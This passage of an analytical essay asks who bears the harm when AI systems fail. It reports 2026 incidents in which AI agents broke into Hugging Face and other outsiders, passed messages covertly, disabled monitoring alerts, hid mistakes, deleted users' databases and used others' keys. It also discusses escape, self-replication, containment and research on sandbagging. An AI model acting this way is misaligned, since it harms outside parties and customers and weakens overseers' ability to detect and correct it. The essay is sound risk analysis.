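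They also have to infer the effect of lasting warming from temperature changes that faded within a few years. People might adapt to a permanent change with different crops or buildings, which would make the true damage smaller. But lasting warming could also have effects that brief variations do not, such as melting ice sheets. In a later version, Bilal and Känzig estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world output by more than 20 percent in the long run and put the social cost of carbon at over $1,200 a ton.

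Another prominent estimate depended heavily on data from one country. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz projected that high emissions would lower world income by about 62 percent by 2100. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) found that leaving out Uzbekistan, whose figures for the late 1990s were faulty, reduced the projected loss to 23 percent. The journal retracted the paper in December 2025. Bilal and Känzig use a different method, so the retraction does not refute their result.

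Their case for unilateral action would also hold if their original estimate of $1,056 a ton were two and a half times too high, assuming an American share of one fifth and a cost of $80 a ton.

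## The record of AI failures: who was harmed

AI failures have so far done much less damage than pandemics or climate change, but they have harmed developers, customers and people who had no dealings with either. Who lost the most depended largely on whose money, data or computers the software could access.

### Losses that stayed with the firm

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, switched on new trading software. A technician had failed to copy the update to one of eight servers, where old code began sending unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that Knight had sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. Its software was ordinary automation rather than AI in the modern sense, but few accidents fit better with the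 hopeful argument that technological catastrophes harm only the reckless actor.

Knight's shares fell by about 75 percent in two days. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million in exchange for roughly 70 percent of it, and a competitor, Getco, took it over in 2013. The firms on the other side of Knight's trades made money, and several large brokers sent their orders elsewhere. Judged by the share price, own loss (d) was about 0.75, while spillover loss (b) was probably below zero. Nearly the whole penalty came from the market, as the SEC's fine added only $12 million.

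Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm to predict what houses would sell for and bought houses to resell at a profit. In 2021 it bought faster to catch up with its rival Opendoor, and it paid too much. That November it announced it would close the home-buying business and lay off about a quarter of its staff. The division lost $881 million that year, and the sellers it had overpaid kept the money.

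The failure ended Zillow's reckless home-buying business but not the company, whose website survived. Its rival Opendoor gained from having one fewer competitor, but it was taking much the same risk and lost $1.4 billion in 2022 when the housing market cooled.

An outage at OpenAI in July 2026 also harmed only the company at first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents in training and testing started using an internal service for software packages to leave one another messages. By 4 July their traffic had overloaded the service and caused an outage, and OpenAI had to rebuild the service. The company reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

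The outage was a small loss to OpenAI alone and could have served as a warning. One team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how significant this was. They treated the outage as a technical fault, so it did not deter them from restarting the cybersecurity tests after repairing the service. Within days, the agents had broken into other companies' systems.

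### Losses to customers

Knight and Zillow traded with their own money. But an AI agent that works for a customer usually has access to the customer's property, so its mistakes damage that property first.

In April 2026, the coding assistant Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the backups disappeared too. Rental businesses lost records of their bookings until the company that hosted the database restored the data.

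Several companies' choices contributed to this accident. PocketOS let the agent work where it could reach live data, the maker of Cursor designed the agent, Anthropic trained the model, and the hosting company kept backups where the same command could delete them. The rental businesses made none of these choices. Anthropic, whose model issued the command, directly lost at most a little business.

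In July, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI incident database entry with a machine-written summary, adds that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. A warning lets careful customers protect themselves, but it may also help a developer argue that customers accepted the risk.

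Chatbots can harm their users more directly. By November 2026, at least eight American states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. If the states are right, the victims may include people who never used ChatGPT but were attacked by someone who did.

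### Hugging Face and other outsiders

The best-documented harm to outsiders followed the outage at OpenAI. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people, to look for material that would help them pass a test. California alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

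The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The investigators found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, and that other customers' models and data were unaffected.

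Another victim was a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. An agent took control of an application the customer was running, found nothing useful in it and kept it as a base for later attacks. Neither the customer nor Modal had any part in the tests at OpenAI.

Hugging Face is hard to place among the groups used here. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) calls it "a rival AI company", and the open models it hosts compete with OpenAI's. But Hugging Face makes its money mainly by hosting other people's work rather than by racing to build the most capable model, so it fits better among the outsiders. If it counts as a rival, OpenAI's accident damaged a competitor, which counts against the hopeful argument.

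The attack did not improve OpenAI's test result. Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's version of the test required, but they continued the attack because they had read that a stricter version also checked the method. Any advantage to OpenAI came earlier, from running the tests quickly and with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products.

Hugging Face also noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that its staff connected the alert to the break-in the next day and then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In both accounts, the accident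 harmed an outside company before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

A smaller case had begun earlier, on 24 May, when OpenAI's agents started writing on a German wiki, a website whose pages visitors can edit, and used it to exchange messages. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator spotted the traffic in June and started deleting it, but backup pages appeared. The editing stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's own network had first looked at the site. The direct harm was the loss of the moderator's time. The moderator had no contract with OpenAI and no obvious way to charge it for that time.

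California alleges two more serious cases. One involves RubyGems, a public library from which developers worldwide install code for the programming language Ruby. The other involves Australian government websites, from which OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data in June 2026. The complaint also refers to foreign government databases of sensitive health information, which fits the claim that the agents reached a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

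An attack on a shared code store can spread much further than edits to a wiki, because anyone who installs a corrupted package can pass the damage on. A breach of a health database can expose only the patients in it, but they cannot undo the exposure by changing a password.

### OpenAI's published incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six incident reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reproduces most of the descriptions, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* covers the remaining one. Later that month, Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*, a Romanian news article, reported nine entries and described three new ones. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened an internal alarm system (Ghaffary,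 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

The table sorts these ten incidents by who bore the harm.

| Incident | Who bore the harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model added unrelated instructions to 27 summaries of its own work | Developer only | Confined to a research model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes from users | Developer only | Happened in training |
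| Model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented earnings figures | Other organisation | The key belonged to someone else |
| Unreleased model put a file on the internet so that it could cite it | Customer | The model did not ask the user |
| Models exchanged messages through an internal code store | Developer only | The store was OpenAI's own |
| Agents shared files through a public file-hosting site | Other organisation | The site had not agreed to this use |
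| Model disobeyed a researcher and exposed an access key in public code | Developer only | OpenAI had to disable the keys |
| Agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | Other organisation | Another company ran the chatbot |
| Instructions hidden in an email copied themselves between agents | Developer only | Happened only in simulations |
| Agents weakened or turned off internal alerts | Developer only | OpenAI listed no outside victims |

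Six of the ten incidents stayed within OpenAI, three involved other organisations, and one involved a customer. None harmed the general public. Some of these classifications are debatable. A "user" in a test of an unreleased model may be an employee or part of a training exercise, and the model that invented earnings figures could also have misled whoever asked for them. The table also counts any contact with another organisation as harm, although the company that ran the chatbot probably lost very little.

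An incident that affects only the developer can also reveal a danger to customers. If GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden from a paying customer, instead of from its trainers, that it had invented data, the customer would have borne the loss. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates OpenAI's discovery of this behaviour to 9 July, the day an agent took control of the application on Modal.

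The chatbot incident on 20 September happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. Playtech reports that the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour in about 15 minutes and a researcher began checking three minutes later, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours in all. California objects that nothing stopped the run automatically. Early detection limits harm to outsiders only if someone acts on it, and here the harm was small mainly because the agent did little.

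### Three totals: 27, more than 80 and more than 100

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its incidents by late September. By 16 November, when California sued, the company had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80.

All three numbers can be right, because they measure different things. One incident can affect many organisations, as the July attack affected Hugging Face, Modal and a Modal customer, so the 100 notifications could come from fewer than 100 incidents. A loss of control during testing can end before it affects anyone outside, so the state's 80 cases were not necessarily all successful attacks, as IBTimes UK points out. If the state's figure is correct, OpenAI had published at most about a third of the cases it knew of.

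Attorney General Rob Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into a company, as one of 80 known incidents. That count gives every incident equal weight, though they may have differed in severity. OpenAI's published list, for example, includes a model that wrote odd notes to itself during training and an agent that used someone else's access key.

California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering people by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by handing over mostly public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

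OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. In a reply to the Associated Press carried by Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI also pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and new reporting framework.

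### Anthropic, Meta and a simulated attack

OpenAI's reply has some support. Calcalist, an Israeli newspaper, carried a Reuters report that Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations without permission, in incidents going back to April 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that a harmful software package published by one of the models had run on 15 computer systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. KPBS reports that Meta has also found its AI systems hacking into places they should not have.

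The hopeful argument that selection will favour prudent developers assumes that some developers are prudent. These disclosures weaken that assumption, because several leading companies had the same kind of accident within a few months. The companies may still differ in how often such accidents happen or how quickly they respond, but the public totals are too incomplete to rank them.

A controlled test avoids part of this problem because researchers can give different models the same task and count the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two OpenAI models in a simulated computer network. It recorded how often the models, without being asked, attacked targets outside their assignment by tampering with software that other people rely on, which is called a supply-chain attack. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed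 such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent.

The newer model completed the attack more than four times as often. The test does not measure attempts separately from successes, so Astra may have been more skilled, less restrained or both. AISI also ran Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so the figures do not predict accidents among ordinary users. They are more relevant to internal testing, where OpenAI also reduced its safeguards before the July attack.

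In a real attack of this kind, the first victims would be people who install the software. An AI developer might be among them, and so might its rivals. A rival that had tested its own models carefully would be no safer.

### What the incidents cost the developers

The largest visible harm to OpenAI was delay. After the Hugging Face attack, it withdrew the research model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of this kind did not restart until 28 August. After the September chatbot incident, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

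Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests. OpenAI lost revenue and perhaps part of its lead, but through a precaution rather than an accident. Stopping an unsafe release hurts a company immediately, even though going ahead may never hurt it.

Anthropic's losses were of the same kind. In August, it stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. When two rivals each lose several weeks, their relative positions change much less than their schedules. Delays at OpenAI help a competitor only if the competitor continues at full speed.

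The legal costs are still uncertain. California is asking a court to order two OpenAI entities to change their practices, give up any profits from unlawful conduct and each pay a $2,500 penalty per violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered.

Both sums are small compared with OpenAI's revenue. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $400,000 in about three minutes and $88 million in about 11 hours. The total could be far higher if a court found that OpenAI had misled customers and counted each of them. A strict order about testing might cost OpenAI more than either sum, because it would affect how quickly the company can develop its next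 models.

The penalties would go to public funds rather than to Hugging Face or the wiki's moderator, although California is also asking for the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained unfairly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, has sued OpenAI separately.

The attack does not seem to have hurt OpenAI's revenue much. In mid-August, a month after the attack, The Business Times reported that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. The September figure was much higher. The two reports may not measure quite the same thing, and revenue would probably have grown without the incidents too, so they cannot show how many customers the attack put off. But they make it unlikely that many customers left.

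Rivals have also faced some of the scrutiny. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that Bonta was also examining Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have caused all of the burden that the investigation places on these companies.

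Congress is also considering liability rules that would apply to every developer. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company wants to advance safety standards "for the entire industry". Such standards might well make testing safer, but competitors would bear some of the burden of OpenAI's accident.

### How reporting distorts the record

The public learns of AI failures mainly when a developer publishes them or a victim notices something wrong. Outsiders can report only the failures that reach them, so the cases they discover necessarily involve harm to outsiders. Developers can also see failures that never leave their own computers, and these make up most of the ten incidents in the table.

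Developers do not disclose every incident they see. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki edits only after Reuters had written about them. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

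According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had also treated the wiki edits as a matter of research rather than security. This affects who finds out, because a security team that discovers a break-in normally has to consider whom to notify, while researchers may save an interesting result for their next publication.

The new framework should lead to more published cases, since any OpenAI employee can now propose one. But technical staff decide what to publish, and they give priority to new kinds of behaviour and to findings that challenge earlier assumptions. A tenth incident of a familiar kind may therefore go unpublished even if it does more harm than the first. OpenAI warns that the reports do not reflect how often its models misbehave.

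The unpublished incidents could change the answer to who gets hurt. In the table, four of the ten incidents affected somebody outside OpenAI. If the same proportion held for all 27 published incidents, about 11 of them would have affected outsiders. If there were 80 incidents in total, the share affecting outsiders would be about 14 percent if none of the 53 unpublished ones did, and 80 percent if all of them did. Only the unpublished records could narrow that range.

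Even OpenAI's internal total depends on how well its monitoring works. In the case that OpenAI disclosed in October, agents turned off alerts in the system that is supposed to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI later published research, which California cites in its complaint, finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If monitoring gets worse as models improve, recorded incidents could fall while actual incidents rise.

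The bias also affects comparisons between companies. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and found more incidents, some of which now appear in California's lawsuit. A company that never looked would have fewer incidents on record. If customers and courts judge developers by how many incidents they disclose, they may punish the developer that searches hardest rather than the one that takes the most risk.

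## Which AI failures would harm only the developer

No AI failure has yet caused a global disaster, so claims about the worst cases rest on argument and expert judgement. The incidents of 2026 are a guide only to milder failures, but they suggest that, as a rule of thumb, a failure hurts mainly the developer when the AI system can reach only the developer's own money, computers and data.

### How severe a loss of control could be

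The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international panel of experts, uses the term "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ..." (quoted in Gruetzemacher, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not qualify, because the models behind them ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could switch them off.

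*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a wider scale. It sorts events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to stop | An agent buys something when the user asked it only to find the cheapest option |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, possible to stop, perhaps at great cost | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow down until people remove it |
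| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, permanent | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues put the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they adapted from an American government threshold for national-level events. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four were strict, and the least damaging would cost about $30 billion.

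Those numbers reflect what people have written about, not what is likely. Extinction may also be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to estimate. Stix and colleagues used one dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a short, expensive failure from a long, cheap one.

The scale also doesn't show who bears the loss. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update did several billion dollars of damage, nearly all of it to other companies. A developer could lose the same amount on an unsuccessful model without costing anyone else money.

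### Losses that stay inside the company

A failed training run is the clearest example of a failure that harms only the developer. A developer can spend months and hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that turns out no better than the last one. Its rivals gain ground, but nobody else is harmed. The developer can endanger others later if it cuts corners to catch up. In Stafford and colleagues' race model, the player that took the most risk was a hostile one slightly behind.

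A model can also waste its developer's money by doing poor research. Developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls coding agents already crucial to this work. A model with aims of its own might do the work badly on purpose, for example by reporting weak results as strong ones. The developer would then pay for computing power and make little progress.

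Only the developer bears this loss as long as the research is about making models more capable. But if a model does poor safety research, the developer may wrongly conclude that its next system is safe and release it, exposing customers and strangers to it. If the developer publishes the results, its rivals may make the same mistake.

An AI that embezzled from its developer or sabotaged the developer's computers would hurt the developer first, because it already has access to those computers and would have to break into anyone else's. Sabotage can do great harm even if the AI gains nothing from it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. A model that corrupted its developer's code and backups might cripple the company without harming anyone else.

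Embezzlement is less likely to harm only the developer, because stolen money is useful to an AI only if it can spend it. The AI could use the money to rent computers from another company. If it then ran a copy of itself on them, switching off the developer's own machines would no longer stop it.

Whether such a failure spreads therefore depends a good deal on what the developer has connected the system to. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires. A spending limit or a blocked internet connection confines more of the loss to the developer, though it does not make the model more trustworthy.

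### Stolen models and faulty products

If a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the developer can still run the model and sell access to it. But the developer loses its lead, and a rival that stole the weights catches up. Theft therefore benefits the thief, and there is no reason to expect thieves to be more prudent than the developers they steal from.

When someone steals an AI model's weights, the loss at first is commercial and falls only on the developer. But the thief can remove the safeguards, sell copies or publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can recall them. The stolen model can then make crimes easier all over the world.

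Most of the harm from a defective product falls on customers from the start. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts AI harms to society into six types by who is accountable and what they expected. The creators may have expected little impact, expected a good impact and got a bad one, or known about the harm and carried on because the product made money.

The number of users can change the kind of harm as well as the amount. In one of Critch and Russell's invented stories, a chatbot advises people under strain to distance themselves from the cause. A six-month trial finds nothing wrong. Then more than half of young adults start using it, whole groups of friends receive the same advice, and many of them leave their jobs or colleges together. The developer would struggle to withdraw the product because it has also released a version that runs offline.

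In another of their stories, a company's automated testing finds that it can attract users by making them cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. The company grows quickly, and its own loss (d) is negative because the defect makes it richer. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how common such products are, but the incentive exists wherever a company earns more when people use a product more, whether or not the product helps them.

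Critch and Russell classify only harms to society, so none of their six types covers a failure that harms only the developer. Their scheme is most useful for the opposite problem, harm for which no single company is accountable. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms reacted to one another and cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion in minutes. People intervened and reversed most of the damage. Because the crash came from the interaction between programs, a firm's losses that day did not reflect how recklessly it had behaved.

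Gruetzemacher expects AI agents to fail in similar ways, by interacting faster than people can supervise them. He recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

### Attacks and misuse

When an AI agent attacks outside systems, the owners of those systems are harmed first. The developer's losses come later, through delays, lawsuits and lost trust, and in 2026 they were small compared with its revenue. A single break-in may harm only one organisation, but many are harmed if the target supplies software or computing power to others, if the attack copies itself, or if agents find weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. The developer's rivals are also exposed if they use the same suppliers.

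An agent does not have to be misaligned to cause serious damage. Stix and colleagues expect that ordinary malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if researchers learned to give AI systems exactly the aims they wanted. A fault in a system that controls a power grid could do as much damage as a plot by a misaligned one.

When someone misuses a model, the harm is even less likely to fall on its developer. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI might accomplish what used to take a team of experts, including making a biological weapon. In a cyberattack, the attacker chooses the victims and is unlikely to choose the company whose model helped. A pathogen that spreads easily from person to person could infect the developer's employees along with everyone else, but it wouldn't damage the company's data centres.

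A developer gains little here by being careful. If it refuses a dangerous request, the criminal can try a competitor's model or download one with no safeguards. The developer loses a customer, the attack may happen anyway, and any new restrictions are likely to apply to the whole industry.

### Would a misaligned AI stay with its developer?

The claim that misaligned AI is a global hazard mainly concerns systems that seek lasting power. Rendall and colleagues, who defend the claim, explain that training rewards a system for what it does, but that the reasons behind its behaviour are largely unknown. A system might therefore behave well in training and pursue some other aim afterwards. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and time, and almost none can be achieved if the system is switched off.

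Such a system would have good reason to leave the developer's computers, because the developer is best able to switch it off and the rest of the world has far more computers, money and energy than any single company. A disaster that ruined only the developer would leave the system with nothing to run on.

The system could cause harm as a side effect, without hating anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose nest lies where an engineer wants to build a hydroelectric dam. The harm would fall on careful and careless developers alike.

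A superintelligent AI could also leave its developer's computers easily. Rendall and colleagues argue that it could spread copies of itself through the internet, as computer viruses do now. They quote the writer Lukas Gloor, who imagines it sending its code to governments with little to lose and promising them world domination.

One developer's caution cannot make up for another's mistake. Suppose ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is about 40 percent. Rendall and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations like this, in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone.

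Stix and colleagues conclude that each government has a selfish reason to make sure that the others do not cause a strict loss of control, because it could begin in one country and would affect every country equally. American nuclear operators were in a similar position after Three Mile Island, but they had all survived that accident and could learn from it.

### The case for containment

In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on AI risk, the economist Robin Hanson said he expected AI progress to come from many small advances that spread from firm to firm. Yudkowsky thought that one AI system might improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. If Hanson was right, no system would be far ahead of the others when it failed, and the first misaligned systems would face many rivals about as capable as themselves.

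Joseph Carlsmith put numbers on this disagreement in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated that if misaligned AI systems sought power and did more than $1 trillion of damage, there was a 40 percent chance that such failures would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost its power. On that estimate, people would usually stop even a very serious failure before it went that far. The estimate is one philosopher's judgement, however, and a failure that did $1 trillion of damage would still harm many people besides the developer.

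Gruetzemacher describes how people might stop an escaped AI system. Any AI system needs computers, networks and electricity to run, and factories and robots to thrive globally, so defenders can cut off its supplies without outwitting it. For smaller incidents, he suggests isolating the affected machines and using other AI systems against the escaped one. For larger ones, he suggests shutting down networks or data centres and, as a last resort, the power supply. The defenders must then find and remove any remaining copies before they restore services, because a dormant copy could restart the incident.

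The first of three main replies is that dangerous systems may not fail early. Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can often recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. If dangerous systems did this, developers would catch the ones that misbehaved during testing and release the ones that misbehaved only later. A run of small, contained failures would look like evidence that containment works, even if more capable systems had not yet tried to escape.

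The defenders' AI systems may also be unreliable. A few companies train most of the leading models using similar methods, so the system meant to stop an escape could have the same flaw as the one that escaped. Rendall and colleagues add that a well-behaved system might not stay that way if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

The most important reply to the hopeful argument is that containment can itself be a general disaster. If a government shuts down a national network to stop one developer's AI, it also stops hospitals, food deliveries and every other developer. Gruetzemacher expects all the larger incidents to cause extreme harm to society, partly through the response. The spillover loss (b) would then be close to the developer's own loss, even though people had contained the AI. His main remedy is to prepare reserves of food and medicine and back-up power, so that a shutdown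 does less harm and officials are less afraid to order one.

Gruetzemacher's plan also begins after someone has detected and confirmed the escape, and he treats detection and confirmation as a separate problem. In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

Experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control of AI, according to the report summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

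Misaligned AI is not always a global hazard. A weak system that fails inside its developer's network can cause a disaster that harms only the developer. If the system is more capable than anything its opponents have, its failure would probably harm others too. In many of the cases between these extremes, people would defeat the system, but bystanders and rivals would suffer much of the harm.

### Can models copy themselves?

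The argument that an AI would spread easily depends on whether a model can copy itself and keep the copy running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists autonomous replication among the abilities researchers should track as precursors of a loss of control. It cites seven studies from 2024 to 2026 on replication and related behaviour, such as resisting shutdown.

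*RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts. A model must obtain money and computing power, get its weights out of the developer's systems, install them on a new computer and keep them running there for a long time. Leading models at the time could do many of the component tasks, including renting cloud computers and copying weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves, but were improving rapidly.

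That finding is too old to settle what models in late 2026 can do. A model that does well on the separate tasks might still fail to complete all four parts in a row while defenders try to stop it, though it needs to succeed only once.

The comparison with computer viruses is also weak because a virus is small and runs on almost any machine, whereas the most capable models need several specialised chips working together. Most of those chips are in data centres whose owners charge for use and watch for unusual activity. As with a disease, copies of a model would have to spread faster than people could remove them. Smaller models could run undetected in many more places, but they would also be easier to defeat.

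### Losing influence without an accident

People could also lose power gradually, without any AI system escaping. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments depend on taxes from people who work.

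If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies and governments will need people less and have less reason to look after them. Companies that profit from the change can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion, making the change harder for voters to reverse. In a milder outcome, people stay well off but have little say in decisions. In a more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and many cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this loss of influence would be global and permanent.

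This process favors less cautious companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to companies that don't. Critch and Russell describe a similar scenario in which firms that keep human workers on principle fall behind until almost every firm has either automated or failed. If dropping oversight makes a firm grow 5 percent faster per period, a cautious competitor's size relative to that firm halves about every 14 periods. Any later harm affects the owners and employees of both firms.

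There may be no culprit to punish. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 classification, describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or event causes. If each company merely replaced some of its staff with AI, it would be hard to hold any of them liable.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such forecasts leave out how people would respond. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and that they describe a society drifting towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, and thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and answer that pressure in one area undermines resistance in another, as when companies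 use their new wealth to defeat laws that would protect workers.

The evidence so far fits the early part of Kulveit and colleagues' account, but it fits a much less alarming future equally well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on total employment, though other research found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also cites a study in which doctors became about 6 percent worse at spotting tumours unaided after three months of working with AI.

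### Who loses in each kind of failure

The table summarises the likely division of losses. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Failure | Developer | Rivals | Outsiders | What would make it general | Own loss (d) and spillover loss (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed training run | Money and time | Gain ground | Little or nothing | A rushed successor | d above b |
| Poor research by its own model | Slower progress | Gain ground | Nothing at first | False findings about safety | d above b |
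| Embezzlement or sabotage | Money, code or data | Gain ground | Customers, if services stop | Access to networks and rented computers | d above b |
| Theft of weights | Its lead | A thief gains; others may lose a little | Nothing until someone misuses the copy | Publication of the weights | d above b |
| Defective product | Lawsuits and reputation, or even a profit | Gain customers or share the distrust | Most of the harm | Many customers on one model | Both usually small |
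| Agent attacking outside systems | Delays and legal costs | Exposed through shared suppliers | Most of the harm | Self-copying attacks; slow defenders | Both small so far |
| Misuse for biological or cyber attacks | Lawsuits and restrictions | Similar restrictions | Nearly all the harm | A contagious pathogen; models nobody can recall | Roughly equal |
| Misaligned AI seeking lasting power | Everything, unless people contain it | The same | The same | Self-copying; capability beyond the defenders' | Roughly equal |
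| Gradual loss of human influence | Gains at first | Cautious ones lose first | Workers, then nearly everyone | Competition spreads it | b may exceed d |

### Are the private losses large enough?

Four kinds of failure clearly hurt the developer more than its rivals: failed training runs, poor research, embezzlement or sabotage, and theft. To meet the selection condition, an accident must also, on average, erase the lead that the reckless developer has built since the previous one.

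If a developer has a speed advantage of 5 percent a period and its accidents don't harm rivals, an accident every period would have to destroy about 5 percent of its resources to cancel that advantage. The loss per accident would have to be 22 percent if accidents happened every five periods, 39 percent if they happened every ten, and 62 percent if they happened every 20.

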